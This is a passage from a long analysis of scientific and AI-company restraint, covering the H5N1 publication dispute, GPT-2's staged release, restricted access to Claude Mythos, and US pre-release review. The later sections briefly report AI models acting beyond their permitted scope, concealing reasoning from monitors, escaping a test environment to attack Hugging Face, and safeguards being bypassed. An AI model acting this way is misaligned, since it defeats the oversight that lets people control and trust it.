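At the end of February, NIH officials said they would ask the board to examine revised manuscripts in which the authors had clarified their results. The board met on 29 and 30 March and, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. Kawaoka's group had worked with a less virulent virus, which explains much of the difference between the votes.

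The members disagreed about what Fouchier had made. The majority thought that neither paper described a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and therefore that publication would not help anyone misuse the work soon. The minority concluded from the same manuscript that Fouchier's virus appeared as harmful as the natural strain. Anthony Fauci, head of the NIH's infectious disease institute, told the Senate committee that many people had wrongly believed that ferrets died after catching the altered virus through the air. Inglesby replied that he had seen no public evidence that the virus would be milder in people.

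They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the mutations to help health officials judge which wild viruses were dangerous and which vaccines to stockpile. The minority answered that existing surveillance could not spot such viruses in time, and that watching for these mutations might distract from others. Inglesby added that farmers would have to cull infected flocks whatever mutations a virus carried.

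Fauci replied that NIH would do little research if it judged every result by its immediate use, because knowledge accumulates in small steps. That is a good defence of basic research, but it applies to almost any result, so it does little to settle whether to publish a dangerous one. A stronger argument for publishing was that redaction would have hidden little from an expert while keeping the details from health officials.

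A classified briefing also influenced the vote. Keim said that intelligence officials left many members with the impression that full publication would add little to the risk of misuse, while withholding the papers would probably harm fragile international agreements on influenza. The members could not check this assessment, because the evidence behind it was more highly classified than the briefing. Members of the cryptography study group had also taken secret claims on trust in 1980, though in that case the government was arguing for restriction rather than release.

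Michael Osterholm, a flu expert on the board, complained in a letter to NIH that the organisers had arranged the meeting to reach this result. He called the information presented "one-sided", according to CTV News, and noted that nobody had briefed the members on how well existing surveillance worked. Keim conceded that the main speakers were the two lead researchers and a collaborator, who all had an interest in publication. He thought experienced scientists could allow for that, and said the members had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. Even so, six hours of hearings without an opposing expert was a weak basis for reversing a unanimous decision.

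The health department accepted the new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, more than five months after the board first recommended redacting it.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier's paper took longer to publish because Dutch law also applied to it. In March the Dutch health minister told parliament that Fouchier would need an export licence to submit the paper for publication outside the European Union. He could have refused the American request, but the Dutch government claimed the power to stop him from submitting the paper without a licence.

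The effect showed at a Royal Society meeting in London in early April, where Kawaoka presented his methods and the mutations he had found, but Fouchier apologised that he could not discuss his own work in detail. He had not yet sent his revised paper to *Science*. He explained in an email to NPR that the journal would have a constitutional right to publish the paper once he submitted it, and that the Dutch government wanted to prevent this. He and his lawyers believed his research was exempt from the rules.

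*Nature*'s news service reported on 17 April that Fouchier intended to submit the paper without a licence. On 23 April the Dutch government held an international meeting of experts to discuss the risks and benefits of publication. The next day the news service reported that he would apply for a licence after all. The government granted it on 27 April, four weeks after the American board had approved publication. *Science* published the paper in June.

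Fouchier received the licence within days, but by applying for it he avoided a confrontation and left the government's claim of authority unchallenged. A researcher outside the United States who agrees to an American request for restraint therefore cannot assume the decision to publish will remain his own.

### Moving the review to the funding stage

Keim told the senators that if he could repeat the process, he would make sure someone assessed the risk "long before it ever came to the Board". The board had reviewed two complicated studies on a very short schedule, when the viruses already existed and the researchers risked losing publications.

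The government had already adopted this approach. On 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's meeting, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to regularly review the research they funded or carried out on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The reviews were meant to identify "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate work whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Fauci's institute examined 381 outside grants and contracts and put 10 in this category, 7 of them on influenza. In February 2013 the government added two more levels of review for proposed H5N1 experiments of this kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies of H5N1 bird flu to require strict reviews*.

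A funder can refuse a proposal or ask for a safer design before a dangerous virus exists. That reduces the risk of both accidents and misuse, and spares researchers a dispute over finished work. But the reviewers have to predict the results. The NSA had approved Rivest's grant proposal without foreseeing RSA, and Osterholm said in 2011 that the flu researchers had not necessarily expected their results.

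The review also covers only federally funded research. Daniel Gerstein, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Senate committee that private sources and other countries paid for much of the research that caused concern. Scientists who take federal grants have to accept the review, as Adleman did in 1980.

From 2014 to 2017 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work on influenza and two coronaviruses, and it ended when the health department adopted a new procedure for reviewing proposals. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14292 suspended federally funded work that it classed as dangerous gain-of-function research until officials replaced the existing policy. They missed the order's 120-day deadline.

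Outsiders have struggled to judge how well these reviews work. GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended that the health department share key information about its risk reviews with researchers, Congress and the public, including the steps it had taken to reduce risk. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would work towards more transparency. In 2012, Inglesby had similarly suggested publishing the ten cases that NIH had identified, without names, so that other scientists could learn from them.

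### Leaving data out of biological AI models

Some developers of biological AI models now exercise restraint even earlier, when they choose the training data. These models learn patterns from genetic or protein sequences and can then predict the effects of a mutation or propose new sequences. Developers who leave some sequences out are trying to limit what the model can do, not to keep the sequences secret, since most are already public.

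The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, took this approach with Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes that it released in February 2025. The institute excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. The model performed poorly on such viruses in the institute's own tests, as intended.

Later that year James Black and colleagues tested whether this protection would last after further training on the missing kind of data. They reported that the training restored a limited part of the lost ability, including on viruses the model had not seen. The result matters most for open-weight models such as Evo 2, which outsiders can retrain without the developer's permission.

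## What AI companies withhold on their own decision

The Arc Institute released Evo 2's weights after trying to keep a dangerous ability out of the model. OpenAI faced a harder choice in February 2019 because it had already trained GPT-2, a language model whose abilities worried its staff. It decided not to release the full weights for the time being.

A company may withhold something to prevent misuse, to protect its lead over rivals, or both. The two motives should lead to different behaviour. A company worried about misuse should withhold dangerous results even if they have no commercial value, and should be willing to publish harmless ones that rivals could use. It should also accept some disadvantage from its restraint, and end that restraint once the danger has passed or others have released the same thing.

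### GPT-2's weights, 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text taken from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, the model could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it often needed several tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code.

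OpenAI did not claim that this would stop everyone. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped to limit how many did so at first while the field discussed what to do. It then released four versions in order of size, measured in parameters, which is another word for weights:

- February 2019: 124 million
- May 2019: 355 million
- August 2019: 774 million
- November 2019: 1.5 billion, the full model

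*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how four outside research groups studied the model during those nine months, under legal agreements that took a long time to negotiate. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. But a group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, although in August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy.

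The company found people discussing misuse online but no strong evidence that anyone had attempted it. It acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several other developers were cautious too. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of a similar model called Grover. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In an *Addendum* to his explanation, he wrote that even an imperfect copy might give someone a cheap starting point for a better one.

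Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published theirs later that month. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they did it with no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data by following links that Reddit users had recommended, and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google supplied. They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. In 2023 people were still downloading their dataset close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

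OpenAI was therefore the only source of a full-sized model for about six months, not nine. Like Gilmore, who posted Merkle's paper in 1989, the Brown students had not promised to withhold anything. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors with technical questions and failed. OpenAI, too, could rarely find out how far other groups had got or whom to ask about unpublished work. Szilard had similarly lacked contact with Joliot.

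Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because motivated people could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had already published. They recommended that laboratories communicate better before release and set up shared arrangements for studying risk. They also noted that each additional partner who receives a model makes a leak more likely. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

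OpenAI's conduct fits its stated security reason fairly well. The company published a paper that helped rivals, paid for months of study, and eventually released the weights. By then other developers had released larger models, so OpenAI lost little by doing so. But publicity is hard to rule out as a motive. EFF, the American digital rights group, criticised OpenAI at the time for hinting at dangers without backing them up, and the announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. A release threshold set in advance would have been good evidence of a security motive. In May, OpenAI listed the factors it was weighing, including the likelihood of replication, but did not say what result would change its decision.

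Jack Clark, who worked on the release of GPT-2, looked back on it in a 2024 essay. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) draws a lesson from Clark's essay: a person can be right about a future danger and still misjudge when it will arrive. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20, about 2,500 times less than the Brown students' estimate.

### Training methods

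OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. Its March 2023 technical report described the model's test results but omitted its size, the computing power and hardware used, the training data and the training method. The company cited competition and safety but did not say which reason applied to which omission. Competition is the more likely reason for omitting the model's size, which helps a rival estimate what the model cost to build but is of little use to a spammer. Details of the training method could help both a rival and someone who wanted a model without safeguards.

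Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, had a stronger tradition of publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to obtain several approvals (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

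The scientists' account suggests a mainly commercial motive. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, they said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Delaying a paper on a rival's weaknesses can have a security reason, because attackers could exploit those weaknesses until the rival fixes them. But a poor test score for Google's own model gives an attacker very little. A fixed six-month delay also suits a company that wants a head start, and it would reduce misuse only if someone used the time to prepare a defence, as Keim hoped vaccine developers would do with the flu papers.

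Outsiders could test this by comparing the papers that DeepMind delayed with those it released at once, but only the company has the list of delayed papers. The comparison would support a security motive if reviewers with no stake in Google judged the delayed papers more dangerous, and a commercial motive if the delayed papers were mainly useful for building products.

AI companies benefit from secrecy in a way that earlier researchers did not. A physicist in 1940 or a cryptographer in 1981 who withheld a paper gave up credit and perhaps a job, whereas an AI company that withholds a method keeps an asset and loses little income by not publishing. The Chinese news article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) quotes Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas, who compares AI with the drug industry, where patents protect findings after publication. Google's 2017 paper on the design behind today's language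 models has become a cautionary tale because Google patented parts of the technology but, according to another researcher, nobody paid Google for it.

The same article describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues, who searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had ever been worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI accounted for almost 40 per cent of all citations in the data, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many companies prefer because journals are slow, so it understates how much they publish, though a blog post can leave out the method. According to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that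 developers now disclose the least about the most advanced models, including little about how they trained them.

This secrecy mostly harms people outside the company, since other researchers cannot check or build on work they cannot read. It may also harm the company. Fortune (2026) reported data from the research firm Zeki showing that DeepMind had been hiring about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and now hired about two. Zeki's researchers suggested that the tighter publication rules had made DeepMind less attractive. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Developers of leading models generally disclose little about training, so a wish to publish methods probably explains only some of the moves.

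### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company withheld it from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems first. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's explanation that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at this work.

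On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing them. Each new partner had to meet security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

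Unlike GPT-2's users, the partners never held the weights, so Anthropic could add organisations in groups without giving up control. Officials in the bird flu case could not make a list of approved users work, but such a list was practical here because one company ran the service and chose its own customers.

But the restriction did not bind rivals, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the end of April. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged it similar to Mythos, if slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI sold it to the public and relied on safeguards that made the model refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a way around those safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly verify the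 final version. Anthropic's partners therefore had only weeks before a comparable model went on general sale, and any extra time before attackers could use one depended on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

Anthropic's choice of partners supports its stated security reason for limiting access. It chose organisations that maintain widely used software and can therefore repair it, and it gave up sales by admitting only a few while a competitor sold freely. But these organisations are also attractive long-term customers. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Lets Claude Mythos Spread Its Glasswings* pointed out that the June expansion came just after Anthropic announced plans to sell shares to the public, when a reputation for having an unusually powerful model was valuable.

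Restricting access also makes it harder for rivals to copy a model by training their own systems on its answers. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and blamed the campaign partly on people linked to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Xataka argues that limited releases protect a company's competitive advantage as well as the public.

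A list of the applicants Anthropic turned away would help to separate the motives. If it refused safe organisations because they competed with it, the reason was commercial. The prices partners paid and a published test for wider release would also help. In June, Anthropic said that wider release would require safeguards strong enough to stop misuse of the model's cyber abilities, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had them yet. It did not say how it would measure the safeguards' strength.

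By October limited releases had become common. Google first offered its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to selected cybersecurity workers. Anthropic supplied one underlying model under two names, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards on Fable in biology, cybersecurity and AI development. Xataka writes that the companies themselves decided who could use their models, except for a suspension in June that US export controls required, and that outsiders could not audit their criteria. Google published Argon's test results itself, and few outsiders had the access needed to check them.

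### Models kept inside the company

That autumn, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the developer conference where it was due to launch. It did so because in tests the model carried on with tasks outside its permitted scope without asking the user. The decision is hard to explain commercially, since the company gave up a product launch and admitted a fault in its own model.

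On 24 November the American news outlet Axios reported, after speaking to more than two dozen people, that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models that many employees considered too powerful to release safely. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), these people said the models surpassed anything on sale in mathematics, science and AI research but were harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that some of the models concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to the people monitoring them.

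Some of the employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff also discussed keeping future models for internal use only (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*) or offering them only through business, scientific and mathematical products (Business Today, *'Stop training new models'*). Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many staff shared these views.

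Neither company announced a general halt. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the cancelled model, for professional use on 17 November. This was about seven weeks after the cancellation and a week before the Axios report. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements might slow later releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed one stage of training to strengthen security.

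Anthropic also said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face that summer supports this, since OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment to carry it out. A company can also keep benefiting from a model it doesn't release. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and volunteers who maintain proof-checking software said they had verified it. A model that capable could also speed up the company's work on its next model while competitors had nothing comparable.

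How a company uses a withheld model internally can indicate why it withheld it. If its own researchers can use the model without restriction, secrecy may be giving the company an advantage. If it also restricts its researchers or pauses training, its caution also slows its own work. OpenAI reported pauses in internal training, and Anthropic suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, but outsiders could see that the launch was cancelled.

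### Reports by outside evaluators

Companies can also withhold evidence about the risks of their models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Both companies were planning to let evaluators work inside the company or test models during training.

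However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that both companies had at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working on their premises would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators at work, and another would have barred an evaluator from working at two laboratories at once.

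Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the two people. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on, one of them said. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say publicly when it had made large cuts.

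Anthropic's exception is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, because a right to approve a report is editorial control, even if temporary. The exception matters most for the firms that outsiders know least about. OpenAI's position is closer to its promise, since readers can at least learn that something large is missing, though they cannot tell whether the missing passage described a trade secret or a danger.

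Someone with knowledge of earlier evaluations told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. An evaluator who wanted to explain why a model deceives its monitors, for example, might have to describe how the company trained it. Security may be a third reason for a cut. If a report explains exactly how to defeat a model's safeguards, publishing it could help attackers until the company fixes those safeguards.

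The content and timing of a cut could help show whether a company made it for security, commercial or reputational reasons. A security cut should remove the working details of an attack but keep the conclusion that the model is vulnerable, and the details should be restored once the vulnerability is fixed. A commercial cut should remove information about training data or design and leave the risk finding intact. If a company removes the finding itself or softens the evaluator's judgement, neither reason explains the cut well, and the more likely motive is reputation. To check, someone outside the company would have to compare the original and published versions.

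In these arrangements the company reads an outsider's report about its own product, whereas in the cryptography review a government agency read work by authors who could ignore its advice. If the contract gives the company approval rights, the evaluator cannot refuse without breaking it, much as Adleman could not refuse a review once he had accepted his grant. The company also chooses who evaluates it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the worry that auditors might expect to lose early access if they shared unflattering results. An evaluator who fears this may soften a report before the company asks for any cuts.

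Stronger terms are possible. According to Stan, Reuters saw a contract stating that laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Employees usually have less freedom. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that in November, Google researchers bound by non-disclosure agreements wanted permission to discuss AI risks in public.

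### How long the withholding lasts

A company's restraint offers much less protection once someone else releases an equally capable open-weight model, because users can remove that model's safeguards. The usual measure of this delay is the time between when a closed model reaches a given level of ability and when the first open-weight model matches it.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated this gap at about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. In April the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had its own product to promote, said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer. These estimates are close to the six months that passed before the Brown students released their copy of GPT-2, although models have become far more expensive to build.

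If the institute's estimate held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched its cyber abilities between August and November 2026. Anthropic's forecast in June implied that many other companies would catch up between December 2026 and June 2027. The institute estimated a typical gap across many models and tasks, so a model with one exceptional skill may stay ahead for longer.

The measured gap can also understate how long a company has had an ability. Suppose a developer finishes a model, tests it privately for two months and then releases it. If an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the measured gap is four months, but the developer has had the ability for six. The comparison also leaves out models that are never released. The unreleased models that Axios described may therefore be further ahead than these figures suggest.

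The estimates indicate roughly how much time withholding weights or restricting access can provide. Four to seven months is enough to repair many software flaws, if the people responsible hear of them and act, but it is too short for defences that take years, such as replacing old industrial equipment.

For training methods, the gap is much weaker evidence. A rival can match a model's ability without learning its method, by finding another method, using more computing power or training on the model's answers. The Brown students matched GPT-2 on most tests without learning exactly how OpenAI had filtered its data, so that detail stayed secret after the ability had spread. A rival may also know the method but still lag for a year because it lacks the chips to use it.

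Measuring how long a method stays secret requires knowing when the company first used it and when an outsider first had it. The company knows the first date but rarely publishes it. Often nobody records the second, because a researcher who changes employers can take an idea along months before it affects a test score or appears in a paper.

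## Voluntary government review of AI models before release in the United States

Some AI companies have let the US government test their models before release since 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for the testing. Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made similar agreements in May 2026. CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

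NIST has no power to license AI models, so it depends on the companies' consent, as the NSA did with cryptographers. Outsiders learn little from the reviews. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every leading developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI's total of 40 evaluations does not show whether any company changed or delayed a model as a result. The early figures for the cryptography review were more informative because they included the number of papers the NSA had objected to.

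### From 90 days to 30

The White House began work on a broader arrangement after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the public. An earlier draft of the resulting executive order would reportedly have given the government 90 days with a model before release. President Trump cancelled a signing of the order in May. He said he did not want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Duque (2026) writes in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* that members of the administration visibly disagreed about how far to go, and that the final text was narrower than many in Washington had expected.

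Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, with a review limit of 30 days. The reduction from 90 days mattered because developers release models so often. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April and had GPT-5.6 ready about two months later, so a 90-day review of GPT-5.5 would still have been running when GPT-5.6 was finished. Thirty days is about half that two-month interval, which is still a considerable delay for a company with competitors.

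### How Section 3 works

Section 3 of the order directs several agencies to design the review with AI developers. From the text that the White House issued, it should work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is over the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others.
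3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners receive the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the partners receive the model, and the public may not receive it until some time later. The order does not limit the time between those two releases, so a company that follows all four steps could finish the government's part in a month and still keep its model from ordinary customers for much longer.

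The order also requires protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers, and that participants may face probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

The NSA makes the main decision, while NIST, which had made the earlier agreements, has only a consulting role. The NSA is well qualified because it both attacks and defends computer systems, but it also wants to use the models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Wanting the models gives the NSA a reason to stay on good terms with their developers. The agency may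 also prefer that foreign governments get the models late or not at all.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. If a model could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking, the order's text would give the NSA no grounds to designate it. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. Developers also worry about biological misuse. In September Anthropic reported that it had stopped several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons.

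Section 3 has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the government and the developer, whereas the cryptography review of 1981 let authors appeal. If officials discovered on the last day of a review that a model could break into power stations, they would have no way under the order to extend the review, and the developer would have no instructions on what to do. Officials are required to share their assessments only "as appropriate".

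Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. This limits how officials may use Section 3, but Section 5 preserves the authority that other laws give to government departments. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company that faced a compulsory demand could not sue for breach of Section 3(c) itself.

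The Congressional Research Service says the scheme might miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for a covered model are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the danger. The last two risks depend on details that the order left to the agencies.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out those details. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official did not describe its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin using it.

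Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that it took place, so outsiders depend on the participants to mention it. In early September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for review and called the process "productive".

Altman's remark is good evidence that a leading developer submitted a model, but it does little to show that the review worked. CBS News did not report what the review found, how long officials had the model, or whether OpenAI changed anything in response. Altman also spoke of working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere". That wording fits CAISI's testing better than a classified benchmark run by the NSA, so it is unclear which tests Astra went through.

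The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare, listed unknowns including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models. If the framework gave the US government exclusive early access to models, companies would lose a second group of expert testers.

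By December the White House was publicly setting dates for a separate voluntary accord that six companies had signed in September. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. They would also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The accord concerns companies' own controls, such as those that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. These terms add no new government test before release.

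### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone.

The department administers controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under those rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, as it did at the bubble memory conference of 1980. A conference organiser can check a guest list, but an online service with very many customers cannot easily establish each one's nationality. This probably explains why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everybody.

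In this case, the department also stretched the usual meaning of an export. It in effect treated the use of a model as an export of it, even though customers received only the models' answers, not the weights. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this application of the controls unprecedented.

The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June the department cleared Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organisations, according to the intelligence firm Stratfor. By October Anthropic was supplying successors to both models. The June clearance resembled step four of the new framework, in which the government helps choose who receives a model first, except that Anthropic could not refuse.

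Section 3(c) did not prevent any of this, because the department was using export control law rather than the order. The freedom to skip the review is less useful to a developer if the government can withdraw the model anyway.

### GPT-5.6 and the Pentagon dispute

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available on 26 June, and told the government beforehand about its plans and the model's abilities. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" on social media. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", but thought agreeing was the best way to reach a wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for one.

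The government requested the delay, and OpenAI waited about twelve days for permission, though no law required it to. The wait was well under the order's limit of 30 days, but the framework did not exist yet, so there were no agreed rules on who could ask for a delay, on what grounds or for how long.

OpenAI had also seen how the government treated Anthropic in a contract dispute. Since February the Pentagon had been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can exclude a company from defence work, and the administration was defending the designation in federal court. According to the Center for American Progress, the dispute began when Anthropic tried to negotiate its terms for providing AI services on classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for such services the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

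The dispute concerned what the Pentagon bought, not what Anthropic released to the public, and it began before the order and the export controls. It still affects the review, because a company deciding whether to refuse a government request will consider everything the government could do to it. The dispute also hurt the government. The NSA is responsible for judging the cyber abilities of new models, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported on 23 June that parts of the agency could no longer use Mythos 5, one of the strongest.

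### Is it licensing in practice?

Adam Conner wrote both the Lawfare article and the Center for American Progress article, so they present one person's argument. He argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may use it. He calls the export controls on Anthropic an implicit threat to every later model, and regards OpenAI's consent two weeks later as a result.

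Critics on the right independently came to a view similar to that of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement, recalled its author's argument when Trump signed the order that the voluntary testing programme was really an involuntary system of approval. In the author's view, the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved this correct. About a week earlier, Axios' *AI+ Government* had described a "shadow AI policy" in which a White House that opposed regulation intervened separately in particular companies, without clear rules.

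The administration bases its account on the order's text, which rules out compulsory licensing under Section 3, and on Trump's stated wish not to slow innovation. It can point out that no company is legally required to submit a model, and it has a security reason for what it did in June. Conner himself accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might have treated Mythos the same way.

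A licensing system normally has a duty to apply, an official who can refuse, and a penalty for going ahead without permission. The published order contains none of these. In the GPT-5.6 case, however, OpenAI did wait for official approval, and the government's treatment of Anthropic had just shown what it could do without a licensing law. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

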